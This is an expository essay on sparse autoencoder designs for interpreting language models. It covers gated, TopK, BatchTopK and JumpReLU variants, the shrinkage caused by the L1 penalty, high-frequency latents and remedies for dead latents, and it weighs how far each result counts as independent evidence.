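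This fix was clearly a patch for one fault, but its derivation implied more than that activations would be too low. Wright and Sharkey tested two of the further implications. Weak features should need the largest multipliers, and they did, with a correlation of −0.71 between a latent's log strength and its multiplier. A feature's frequency should not matter, but frequent latents needed larger multipliers, with a correlation of 0.79, and most of this relationship remained after controlling for strength. So the account had some excess content, and one of its two tested predictions held. But that content was all about how autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty behave, not about Pythia.

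### Separating whether from how much

The encoder of a baseline SAE does two jobs with one number. If the number is positive, the latent is in use, and the size of the number sets how much of the latent's direction goes into the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that the L1 penalty is necessary for the first job, since something has to keep most latents off, but only does damage in the second. Their gated encoder computes the two separately:

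$$\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The bracketed condition is the gate, which equals 1 for each latent whose gate value is positive and 0 for the rest. The other factor is the magnitude path, which estimates each latent's strength. The ⊙ multiplies the two lists latent by latent.

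An appendix to the April 2024 paper uses a toy case to explain an advantage of this design that is separate from shrinkage. An encoder takes a reading along one direction. When the feature is absent, interference from other features produces readings that average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When the feature is present, the readings average 2, with a standard deviation of ½. An ordinary ReLU latent fires above some threshold and outputs the distance from that threshold. With the threshold at 0, it outputs the strength correctly but fires on half of the inputs that lack the feature. Moving the threshold to 1 cuts that share to about 16%, but a reading of 2 now comes out as 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but exaggerates the differences, and readings of 1.5 and 2.5 come out as 1 and 3. A gated latent can output 0 for readings below 1 and leave higher readings unchanged.

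Two separate encoder matrices would increase the total number of parameters by half. The designers therefore tied the weights, so that both paths use the same direction for each latent and differ only in scale and bias, which adds just two parameters per latent. Tying the weights also makes the gated encoder equivalent to a single layer with a jump in its activation function, the form that the JumpReLU SAE later used directly.

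The gate is awkward to train because its output jumps from 0 to 1, and gradient descent gets no signal from a jump. The loss gets round this with three terms:

$$\lVert x - \hat x(\tilde f(x)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}(x)) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat x_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}(x))) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the error of the actual reconstruction. The second applies the L1 penalty to the positive gate values, before the jump. By itself, this penalty would push every gate shut, so the third term penalizes the error of a second reconstruction made from those same gate values. This second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the third term can train the gate but cannot alter the dictionary.

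The last two terms together are the baseline's loss with a fixed decoder. In effect, a gated SAE contains a baseline SAE, which shrinks activations as before, and uses it only to decide which latents fire. In the one-latent example with λ = 1, the gate value still settles at ½. Since ½ is positive, the latent fires, and the magnitude path can double the value to the correct strength of 1.

### Results on three language models

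Running the decoder twice increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the baseline SAEs 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair. They trained both kinds on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B, using the residual stream and the outputs of other components in several layers. Gated SAEs had the better sparsity–fidelity curve almost everywhere (the April paper mentions an exception at one site in Gemma-7B), and at many sites they needed about half the L0 for the same fidelity. In the residual stream of Gemma's layer 20, a gated SAE recovered 97.1% of the loss with an average of 12.3 active latents, while a baseline SAE needed 27.8 to do the same.

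"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" measures shrinkage with the *relative reconstruction bias*, γ, the number by which to divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the original activations. A γ of 1 means no bias, and below 1 the reconstructions are too short. Gated SAEs scored close to 1. Baseline SAEs mostly scored lower, especially when the penalty was strong. In layer 13 of Gemma-7B, the baseline's γ fell from 0.98 to 0.81 as the penalty coefficient, λ, rose from 0.00002 to 0.00009.

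Some of the Gemma comparisons are less impressive than they look because the baselines trained badly. In the layer-6 residual stream, 61% to 95% of each baseline's latents were dead, while most of the gated SAEs kept more than 90% of theirs alive. A better curve at such a site may mostly reflect that difference. The layer-20 comparison is fairer, since 88% of that baseline's latents were alive.

The group also ran a blinded study of how interpretable people found the latents. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, half of them gated and half baseline, in random order. Raters tried to explain the inputs that activated each latent most, then marked it as interpretable (2 points), "maybe" (1) or uninterpretable (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test for higher interpretability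 gave p = .060, just above the usual .05 threshold. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues state in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the final version of the work, that every rater was an author of the paper or a colleague of one. They concluded only that the two kinds of latent are similarly interpretable, which seems right, since the results are consistent with either a modest advantage for gated latents or none.

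### How much of the gain comes from curing shrinkage?

The most informative experiment in the paper tests whether fixing shrinkage alone would have been enough. The group froze trained baseline SAEs of the same width as the gated ones, then learned one rescaling factor and one shift for each latent, used only to estimate that latent's strength. This is close to Wright and Sharkey's patch, and the result has the same architecture as a gated SAE. The only difference is that its encoder and decoder directions come from training with an ordinary L1 penalty.

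Patching the baselines removed their shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between their curve and that of the gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that gated training helps mainly by finding better encoder and decoder directions.

Their ablations, in which they changed one part of the method at a time, support the same conclusion. Performance dropped when they unfroze the decoder in the third term of the loss, which let the penalised gate values influence the dictionary, as we would expect if the penalty distorts directions. Removing the separate scale for the magnitude path slightly hurt performance. So did untying the two encoders, despite the extra parameters. They ran all of these tests, and the rescaling test, only on the one-layer model.

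"Better directions" could refer to the encoder, the decoder or both. The decoder contains the dictionary, which is supposed to approximate the model's own features. In an appendix to the April paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the dictionaries separately by discarding the trained encoders and using a slower, more powerful search algorithm to choose latents from each dictionary. Gated dictionaries kept what they call a "small but real advantage" at most levels of sparsity. However, the best baseline dictionary was about as good as the best gated one. It came from an SAE with a weak penalty and an L0 of about 99, whereas the best gated dictionary came from one with an L0 of about 20. So baseline training can produce a comparable dictionary, but the encoder trained with it uses far too many latents. Much of what gated training adds seems to be a better encoder.

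In a later toy experiment, much of the error that could be corrected came from imprecision in the encoder rather than shrinkage, which fits the appendix quite well. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small synthetic model, kept the choice of active latents fixed, and re-optimised their strengths on each input. This removed 91% of the squared error of an SAE with an L1 penalty and raised its activations by 22.5% on average. But it also removed 65% of the error of a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty and whose average activation hardly changed. The 91% reduction does not imply a larger role for shrinkage than the rescaling test found, because Bal's procedure can adjust every activation individually, while the test has only two numbers per latent to use on all inputs.

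Part of the remaining gap may come from poorly placed thresholds, which the rescaling test does not rule out. Baseline SAEs tend to have many latents that fire very weakly. Each adds as much to L0 as a strong one but contributes little to the reconstruction. The patched baselines kept these weak latents because they inherited the original decisions about when to fire. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that switching them off after training might close some of the gap. Glen Taggart's *ProLU*, a parallel project from the same spring, makes this explanation more plausible, since it used a similar threshold and also improved on the standard SAE while keeping the L1 penalty. The rescaling test is good evidence that the baseline had a problem besides shrinkage, but weaker evidence that the directions account for all of the remaining gap.

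### Excess content, or a better score?

The rescaling test meets half of the condition for confirmed excess content. If shrinkage were the only problem, the patched baselines should have caught up with the gated SAEs, but they stayed behind. This result follows from the claim behind the gated SAE, that the penalty also distorts directions, but not from the simpler account behind Wright and Sharkey's patch.

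It is less clear whether the method meets the other half of the condition, that the designers did not use the result in building it. They set out to improve fidelity at a given L0, and would have been unlikely to publish a gated SAE that had no advantage, so the higher curve is no independent support. But they could not arrange in advance how much of the advantage would come from curing shrinkage and how much from everything else. If the patch had closed the whole gap, gated training would have been just a more elaborate way of rescaling latents. The division of the gain is therefore a real finding. It is probably also use-novel, though the paper presents the suspicion about directions together with its test, so we cannot tell whether the prediction came first.

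However, this is a finding about autoencoders. In this experiment, a direction counts as better if it helps to reconstruct activations from fewer latents, and nobody tested whether it is closer to anything the language model uses. The final paper suggests that gated SAEs should also work well on models that were not tested, because the theory behind them makes "no assumptions about LM architecture". That generality is useful in a tool, but it also means that the tool's success tells us little about how language models represent things. The paper acknowledges that its evaluations do not test whether the dictionaries contain variables that play a causal role in the model's computation.

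A higher sparsity–fidelity curve may not mean better features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published two months before the gated SAE paper, describes another attempted cure for shrinkage, a penalty that acts on weakly active latents much as L1 does but levels off for strongly active ones. It improved the curve, often by a wide margin, but the latents were much harder to interpret, and many fired very frequently, some on more than 10% of inputs. The team varied the penalty and the architecture, could not fix the problem, and set the idea aside. In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a later post on a similar problem, one author defends ad hoc training procedures because they often work surprisingly well in machine learning, as long as the metrics measure what you care about. The standard metrics evidently failed to do that for the levelling penalty.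 Gated SAEs avoided that failure, according to the rating study, but the study gives little evidence that their latents are better than the old ones.

Even if the penalty was distorting directions, the gate may not have been necessary to stop it. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) kept the baseline architecture but replaced the sum of activations in the penalty with a sum of their p-th powers. They lowered p from 1 to 0.2 during training, so that the penalty came closer to a count of active latents. On models trained to play chess and Othello, this did about as well as the gated SAE, both on the usual sparsity-fidelity curve and on tests of whether latents track the positions of pieces on the board.

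## What did TopK and JumpReLU add beyond removing the L1 penalty?

The gated SAE keeps the L1 penalty but applies it only to the gate. TopK and JumpReLU, two variants from the summer of 2024, drop it. If the L1 penalty harmed more than just the activation strengths, as the rescaling test suggested, both should beat a baseline SAE, even one corrected for shrinkage.

### Keeping the k largest latents

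Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, took the TopK method from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. The encoder computes a number for each latent, its *pre-activation*, then keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

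Suppose that five latents have pre-activations of 3.0, 0.4, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.3, and that only the two strong ones reflect features that are present. With k = 2, TopK outputs (3.0, 0, 2.0, 0, 0), which removes the weak latents and leaves the strong ones unchanged. A ReLU would leave four latents active. Lowering every bias by 0.4 during training would zero the two weak ones, but it would also reduce the strong ones to 2.6 and 1.6. TopK training also has no L1 penalty that could be reduced by shrinking the strong latents.

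To check this on trained SAEs, Gao and colleagues ran a refinement test. For each input, they kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, then searched for the non-negative activation strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the strengths rose on average, as expected if the penalty had been shrinking them. In TopK SAEs the changes were smaller and showed no upward bias.

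Refinement also improved the ReLU SAEs' reconstructions, but it closed only part of the gap between them and the TopK SAEs. This agrees with the rescaling test on gated SAEs, and refinement is in one respect the stronger test because it can set every strength separately on every input. Both tests keep the original choice of active latents, though, so weak latents that should have been off may explain some of the remaining gap. Gao and colleagues also found evidence for this, since training a ReLU SAE with a light L1 penalty and then cutting off its weak activations sometimes worked better than reaching the same L0 with a heavier penalty.

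So a second group, using a different architecture, found that the L1 penalty does damage beyond shrinkage. By Carrier's way of counting, this is more support for the same fact. A less expected result is that, for a given squared error at an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs disturbed GPT-2 small's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions. TopK training doesn't use those predictions, so its errors must fall where they affect the predictions less. This would be a good candidate for excess content if anyone had derived it from the idea behind TopK, but Gao and colleagues only report it.

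### Were the scaling laws predictions?

Because k sets L0 exactly, Gao and colleagues could vary sparsity and width independently and measure how the error depended on both. For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4 activations, they fitted a formula that, with its constants rounded, comes to

$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

where n is the width and L is the fraction of variance left unexplained. The first term falls as the dictionary widens, and falls faster when k is larger. The second doesn't depend on width at all. With k = 32, the formula gives an error of 42% at 131,072 latents and 30% at 16 million, and it never goes below 20%. It holds only while k is small compared with the dimension of the activations.

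Gao and colleagues included the second term, which they call the irreducible loss, because it made the fit much better, though they write that it was "initially not clear" that there should be one. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features. In the extreme case, part of each activation would be unstructured noise, which a wider dictionary hardly helps to reconstruct. If so, the central assumption of SAE research, that activations are sparse combinations of feature directions, is only partly true. However, the irreducible loss describes only the range of widths they trained, since an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything.

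Gao and colleagues fitted the laws after training the SAEs. Researchers had long used power laws to describe language model training, and in April 2024 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had published a similar analysis for SAEs on a four-layer model in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Gao and colleagues adopted their approach for one of the laws. The idea of keeping the k largest latents does not imply a power law or the six constants, which came from the runs that the formula describes. On Zahar's condition, those runs cannot also support the formula. Fixing the constants on narrow SAEs and then forecasting the error of a much wider one would have been a real prediction. Gao and colleagues also found that error fell more steeply with width for TopK than for ReLU SAEs, but they had no prior reason to expect this.

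TopK improved measurement here because it let Gao and colleagues choose L0 directly. To compare other SAEs at a fixed L0, they had to interpolate between runs. The irreducible loss they found with TopK is at least a hint about the activations themselves.

The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Only 7% of its latents were dead, partly because of an auxiliary loss. This was a considerable engineering success, but Gao and colleagues concede that even at this size, many of the latents' activations, "especially in GPT-4", do not yet have a single clear meaning.

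### The trouble with a fixed k

TopK also introduced a problem that Gao and colleagues describe as overfitting to k. Raising k slightly after training improves the reconstruction, but raising it further makes the squared error substantially worse. Training uses only the k largest pre-activations, so nothing trains the next largest to improve the reconstruction. ReLU SAEs do not have this problem because every latent with a positive value takes part in training.

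The remedy, Multi-TopK, adds one eighth of the loss at 4k to the loss at k. Gao and colleagues found that this was enough to make the SAE usable at any number of latents, though reconstruction at k itself became slightly worse. This is one of the clearest ad hoc repairs in SAE research, because its designers chose the weighting to remove a known fault and claimed nothing further about activations. They also found that a Multi-TopK SAE works equally well with a fixed number of latents or a fixed threshold, but this is another way of saying that the extra latents are now usable.

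A deeper objection to TopK is that it gives a full stop as many latents as a technical term. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation and said it would be ideal to constrain the average number of active latents, which BatchTopK does. Suppose a batch has two inputs, with pre-activations (5, 4, 3, 0.2) and (2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), and k = 2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first input, and 2 and 0.3 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest numbers in the batch, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first input gets three latents and the second gets one.

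After training, Bussmann and colleagues switch to one fixed threshold so that an input's latents don't depend on the other inputs in its batch. The threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation kept in each batch.

The rationale for moving from TopK to BatchTopK is that inputs contain different numbers of features. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the prior over latents that each method implies. TopK constrains sparsity separately for each input, so the implied penalty for an extra latent can differ between inputs, while BatchTopK applies the same penalty across the batch. If inputs do differ in this way, a BatchTopK SAE should activate more latents on some tokens than on others. Bussmann and colleagues found tokens with a single active latent and others with more than 80, which they took as support for their view that a fixed k is too restrictive.

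The variation in latent counts alone is weak support, because any shared threshold will produce different counts if some inputs have larger pre-activations than others. The marker at the start of each text carries little information and got very few latents, which is stronger evidence. A proper test would compare the number of latents on ordinary tokens with an independent measure of how much the model represents at those tokens. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at k = 16, 32 and 64, in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues did not assess interpretability, but expected it to be about the same because the architectures are similar.

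In Lakatos's terms, BatchTopK is a better step than Multi-TopK. It follows from the original plan of getting the best reconstruction at a given average L0, and it replaces an assumption that TopK's designers thought was probably wrong with a testable one.

### A threshold for each latent

The JumpReLU SAE removes the L1 penalty by a more direct route, putting L0 itself into the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published it in July 2024. A latent with pre-activation z and threshold θ outputs

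$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the last factor is the number of active latents. Take a single latent that would reconstruct its feature perfectly. Keeping it on costs λ, and switching it off adds an error of z². It is therefore worth keeping on when z is greater than √λ. With λ = ¼, the best threshold is ½, and a latent of strength 1 stays at exactly 1.

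The difficulty is that gradient descent cannot find this threshold directly. Moving θ from 0.50 to 0.51 makes no difference to an input unless its pre-activation lies between those two values, so for almost every input the gradient is zero. But a few inputs in a large dataset do lie there, so the *average* loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out its slope for latent i:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

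Here Iᵢ is the squared error added by switching the latent off, averaged over inputs at the threshold. λ is the penalty removed by switching it off, and pᵢ(θᵢ) measures how common these inputs are. If Iᵢ is larger than λ, the threshold should decrease.

To estimate the slope from a batch, the group used only inputs with pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. This method, called a straight-through estimator, keeps the jump when computing the output but treats it as a steep ramp when computing the gradient. The estimates are noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide, and the group settled on a width of 0.001 after trying several. Only the thresholds receive a gradient from the L0 penalty, so the encoder and decoder directions learn only from the reconstruction error, as they do in a TopK SAE.

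The encoder itself was not new, because a gated SAE with tied weights already has the same form. Write u for the reading that its two paths share. The gate opens when u + b_gate is positive, and the magnitude path outputs z = su + b_mag, where s is a positive scale. Substituting one into the other, we find that the gate opens exactly when

$$z > b_{\text{mag}} - s\,b_{\text{gate}}$$

If the right-hand side is positive, this is a JumpReLU with that value as its threshold. The two kinds of SAE can therefore compute the same functions, so comparing them mainly means comparing their losses.

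In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers recalls that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 worsened the curve, leaving it not significantly better than the gated SAE's. The recollection is informal, but it suggests that any advantage over the gated SAE comes from the L0 penalty.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens, at three sites in each of three layers. At a given L0, splicing a JumpReLU SAE into the model consistently harmed its predictions less than splicing in a gated SAE. Compared with a TopK SAE, the harm was equal or slightly smaller.

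To assess interpretability, five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 samples, or 135 per architecture. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each latent had mostly one meaning, and the three architectures got similar ratings. A language model, Gemini Flash, also described 1,000 latents per SAE and predicted their activations from the descriptions. Its predictions were slightly better for JumpReLU latents than for gated ones, but the spread within each architecture was far larger than the difference between them.

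The group called the JumpReLU SAE a "mild improvement", partly because it takes less computation to train. That seems fair. The JumpReLU SAE rests on the same picture of activations as the gated SAE. The L0 loss isn't arbitrary, since an L1 penalty was only ever a substitute for it, but the only new result the change gave anyone reason to expect was a better curve.

### Why published rankings conflict

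Even the order of the curves depends on who measured them.

| Comparison | Language model | Width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 131,072 | TopK harms predictions less than the alternatives, including gated |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | About 131,000 | JumpReLU harms predictions less than gated, and as little as TopK or slightly less |
| Bussmann and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 12,288 | BatchTopK beats JumpReLU on squared error and on predictions |
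| Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | BatchTopK beats JumpReLU on squared error, but on predictions only at k = 16 |

One reason is the choice of fidelity measure. On Gemma 2 2B, which variant does best at k = 32 and k = 64 depends on whether fidelity is measured by squared error or by damage to the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues likewise found that TopK and gated SAEs had about the same squared error, but TopK preserved the model's predictions better.

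The results also differ because the papers hold different things equal. The gated SAE paper matched training compute, whereas Gao and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, which doesn't penalize a method for using more compute. Shi and colleagues add that the studies of gated and TopK SAEs handled dead latents differently, and conclude that the ranking of the two depends on the protocol. However, dead latents probably don't explain the gated SAE's worse results on Gemma 2 9B. About 40% of its latents were dead in one layer, but a version trained with a modified penalty avoided the problem and had a similar curve.

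Training settings also differ. Bussmann and colleagues used 1 billion tokens per SAE, an eighth as many as the JumpReLU paper, and a learning rate about four times as high. They used the same optimiser settings for every method, including a momentum value that the JumpReLU designers had abandoned because lower values worked slightly better. This is consistent across methods but may understate how well JumpReLU can perform. Bussmann and colleagues also object that the JumpReLU paper compared SAEs with noticeably different sparsity. This is a problem for the rating study, which used the SAEs closest to an L0 of 20, 75 or 150, but less so for the fidelity curves, which plot each SAE at its actual L0.

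All of these variants beat a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. The differences among them are so small that their ranking can change with the model, the measure or the learning rate, so these differences are poor evidence for any claim about how language models represent features.

### Latents that fire too often

Dropping the L1 penalty also increased the number of *high-frequency latents*, which fire on over 10% of tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more of these than gated SAEs, which had few. When the threshold was 1% of tokens instead, gated SAEs often had as many or more. High-frequency latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 out of about 131,000. But 80 of them would add at least 8 to L0, a sizeable share when L0 is below 100. They also tend to be harder to interpret, and they fit badly with the idea that each latent stands for a rarely active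 feature.

Anthropic's levelling penalty, which also spared strong activations, had led to the same problem. Perhaps the L1 penalty had been preventing such latents. The JumpReLU developer who recalled the L1 experiment guessed that the penalty would have removed them, but the group had not checked.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why an L0 penalty does so little to prevent high-frequency latents. Average L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so the penalty doesn't depend on how that total is divided among them. Ten latents that each fire on 5% of tokens incur the same penalty as one that fires on 41% and nine that each fire on 1%. If the frequent latent helps reconstruction, training will keep it. The same reasoning applies to TopK.

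In a footnote to the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a change to the loss could remove high-frequency latents, but suggested that this might push the fidelity curve back towards that of the gated SAEs. In that case, JumpReLU's advantage would have come from allowing these unwanted latents. They made this prediction before the test, and the result could have counted against the method.

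Smith and colleagues' new penalty in effect provides the test. Writing pᵢ for how often latent i fires, it has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

This penalty is almost the same as the ordinary L0 penalty for latents that fire much less often than the chosen frequency p₀, but it rises steeply above p₀. If p₀ is 10%, the penalty is 1.1 times the ordinary one for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens, and six times for a latent that fires on half of them. The group trained SAEs with this penalty on one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. High-frequency latents largely disappeared. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU but still compared favourably with gated and TopK SAEs.

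The pessimistic suggestion was therefore wrong, at least for that layer and for reconstruction error, and most of JumpReLU's advantage did not depend on high-frequency latents. This is the riskiest test the method has passed, though it still supports only a claim about fidelity. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, later used a similar penalty for a large public release of SAEs and eliminated every latent with a firing frequency above 10%. Their fidelity curves cover only the new SAEs, so they do not add to the test. The group also said it was now "less excited" about research into new SAE architectures.

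Whether the penalty improves the latents is much less clear. When Smith and colleagues weighted interpretability scores by how often each latent fires, the new SAEs tended to do better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, but gated SAEs scored best at low L0. They also worried that the penalty might just split each frequent latent into several rarer but equally obscure ones, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". They had not combined it with other recent changes, such as those in an Anthropic update from January 2025. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* asked how anyone knew that these latents were a fault. They might represent something in the model that is active on most tokens, and splitting them would then take the SAE further from the model's own features. One of the developers agreed that this was quite plausible.

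Some evidence supports the commenter. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that most high-frequency latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. We would expect such pairs if the model has a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent cannot go below zero and the SAE needs one for each sign. When the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start, the individual latents changed but together spanned the same subspace, which would be unlikely if the subspace were an accident of training. This shows that the subspace is a stable property of the activations, though not that the model uses it. It also counts against the assumption that activations consist entirely of rarely active features, and the researchers found it by studying latents that the designers of these SAEs had regarded as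 a defect.

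## Do the cures for dead latents rest on any claim about language models?

The number of latents that die depends heavily on which activations the SAE is trained on, so we might learn something about the model from dead latents. Most researchers have treated them as a problem with training, and they look less informative than high-frequency latents because a latent that never fires cannot represent anything.

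### How a latent dies

Suppose that an SAE with an L1 penalty still has an error e on some input, and that one more latent fires at strength f along its decoder direction d, which has length 1. The part of the loss that depends on f is

$$\lVert e - f d \rVert_2^2 + \lambda f$$

and its slope is 2f − 2(e·d) + λ. Gradient descent therefore raises f only when e·d is greater than f + λ/2, which means that the direction must match the error well enough to outweigh the penalty. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction rarely matches anything well. Most new latents are therefore pushed down when they fire, and some end up with a negative pre-activation on every input.

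A latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input gets no gradient. ReLU turns both −0.1 and −0.2 into zero, so a small change to the latent's encoder weights doesn't affect the loss. Its decoder direction gets no gradient either, because the SAE multiplies that direction by zero. The latent can recover only if something else changes, such as the bias that all latents share. In a TopK SAE, a latent with a positive pre-activation can also be dead, if on every input at least k other latents have larger pre-activations.

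In February 2024 Anthropic gave a similar explanation for the cluster of almost silent latents that Bricken and colleagues had found. Neel Nanda had noticed in a replication that these latents had nearly the same encoder direction, even in SAEs trained from different random starts, while their decoder directions looked random. Anthropic traced the shared encoder direction, which might have been a discovery about the language model, to a few of the model's neurons that are weakly active on all inputs. Because these neurons give the encoder an almost constant input, a latent can use them as an extra negative bias, which lowers its activation further. The team concluded that the L1 penalty was killing latents before they learned a useful direction.

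### How many die

Researchers usually count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire for 10 million tokens, or if it fires on fewer than one token in 10 million. Some use much lower thresholds. Anthropic used 2 million tokens in January 2024, and Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used 100,000 test inputs. A latent for something that occurs once in a million tokens would fire about ten times in 10 million tokens, but would have a 90% chance of not firing in 100,000. Simon and colleagues found that their counts of dead latents levelled off by 100,000 inputs, but most of their SAEs had only 8,192 latents. Wider SAEs probably have more live latents that rarely fire.

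Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they trained SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small without countermeasures. Anthropic found that the share of dead latents grows with width and can easily exceed half in very large SAEs. In its later SAE with 34 million latents, only 12 million were alive.

Researchers disagree about which architectures produce the most dead latents. Gated SAEs kept far more latents alive than baseline SAEs in one layer of Gemma-7B, but did badly in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Gao and colleagues found that their ReLU, gated and ProLU SAEs had about as many dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer. But they used one cure for the TopK SAEs and another for the rest, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

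The share of dead latents can depend heavily on the network under study. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on many networks and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In the protein model ESM3, the share fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

### The cures

Bricken and colleagues used *resampling* in 2023. At intervals during training, they gave dead latents new weights that pointed in directions the SAE was reconstructing badly.

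In January 2024 Anthropic replaced this with *ghost gradients*. At each training step, the dead latents alone make a second reconstruction, with an exponential function in place of ReLU. The method rescales this second reconstruction to half the length of the main reconstruction's error and trains the dead latents to match that error. The exponential always has a positive slope. At a pre-activation of −2, its output and slope are both about 0.14, while ReLU's are both zero. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute for training an SAE, but left very few dead latents and often none.

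In February Anthropic reported that ghost gradients made little difference on larger models. By April it had stopped using them, along with resampling, because its new training recipe left fewer than 1% of latents dead.

That recipe made three relevant changes. It started the encoder as the *transpose* of the decoder, so that each latent initially reads along the direction it writes. Such a latent fires when the input points its way, which makes its contribution more likely to reduce the error. The recipe also raised the penalty coefficient gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, which presumably gives latents time to become useful. Finally, it weighted each latent's L1 penalty by the length of its decoder direction:

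$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

An SAE can then no longer lower the penalty by lengthening its decoder directions, so their length doesn't need to be fixed. The team thought this was its most important change, but made it to lower the training loss rather than to reduce the number of dead latents. The team had not tested every change separately, so we cannot tell which of them prevented dead latents.

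Gao and colleagues also initialized the encoder as the decoder's transpose and added an auxiliary loss called *AuxK*, which trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. AuxK has a weight of 1/32 and adds about 10% to training compute. Together, these two changes accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents, and the SAE with 16 million latents ended with 7% of them dead.

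A January 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread addressed dead latents more directly by adding a small penalty for every latent that does not fire, so each silent latent gets a gradient on every input. The team found this "extremely helpful".

### Are the cures ad hoc?

None of these cures came with a claim about what language models represent. The claims were about optimisation, such as that the remaining error is a good place to look for new latents. The designers all knew about dead latents beforehand, so reducing the number doesn't independently support any of these claims.

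The claims can still have further consequences. For example, if ghost gradients help by reviving dead latents, they should not help when applied to live ones. Anthropic tested this by accident when a bug in its code treated every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The team admitted that it did not understand well why or when the method helps.

AuxK also doesn't work the way its design suggests. Simon and colleagues point out that it applies ReLU to the dead latents, so those with negative pre-activations still get no gradient. In their experiments, AuxK mainly kept the pre-activations of other latents from falling below zero.

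Most of these cures are ad hoc by the same standard as Multi-TopK, because they remove a known fault and have produced no confirmed new predictions. But this is a serious criticism only if a repair protects a claim from evidence against it. If dead latents are just a failure of training, they are not evidence against the claim that activations are sparse combinations of features, so curing them doesn't protect that claim. In that case, Lakatos's test is of little use for judging the cures.

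However, the cures assume that the model has more features than the SAE has live latents. The 22 million dead latents in the Anthropic SAE could instead mean that the model had only about 12 million features to find. If so, reviving them would fill the dictionary with latents that correspond to no feature.

Gao and colleagues found that dead latents made reconstruction substantially worse, so there was more for additional latents to capture. But a latent can reduce the reconstruction error without matching a feature, and some revived latents barely reduce it. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared AuxK with their own cure on SAEs with up to a million latents. At the largest widths, AuxK left fewer dead latents than their cure but gave worse reconstructions.

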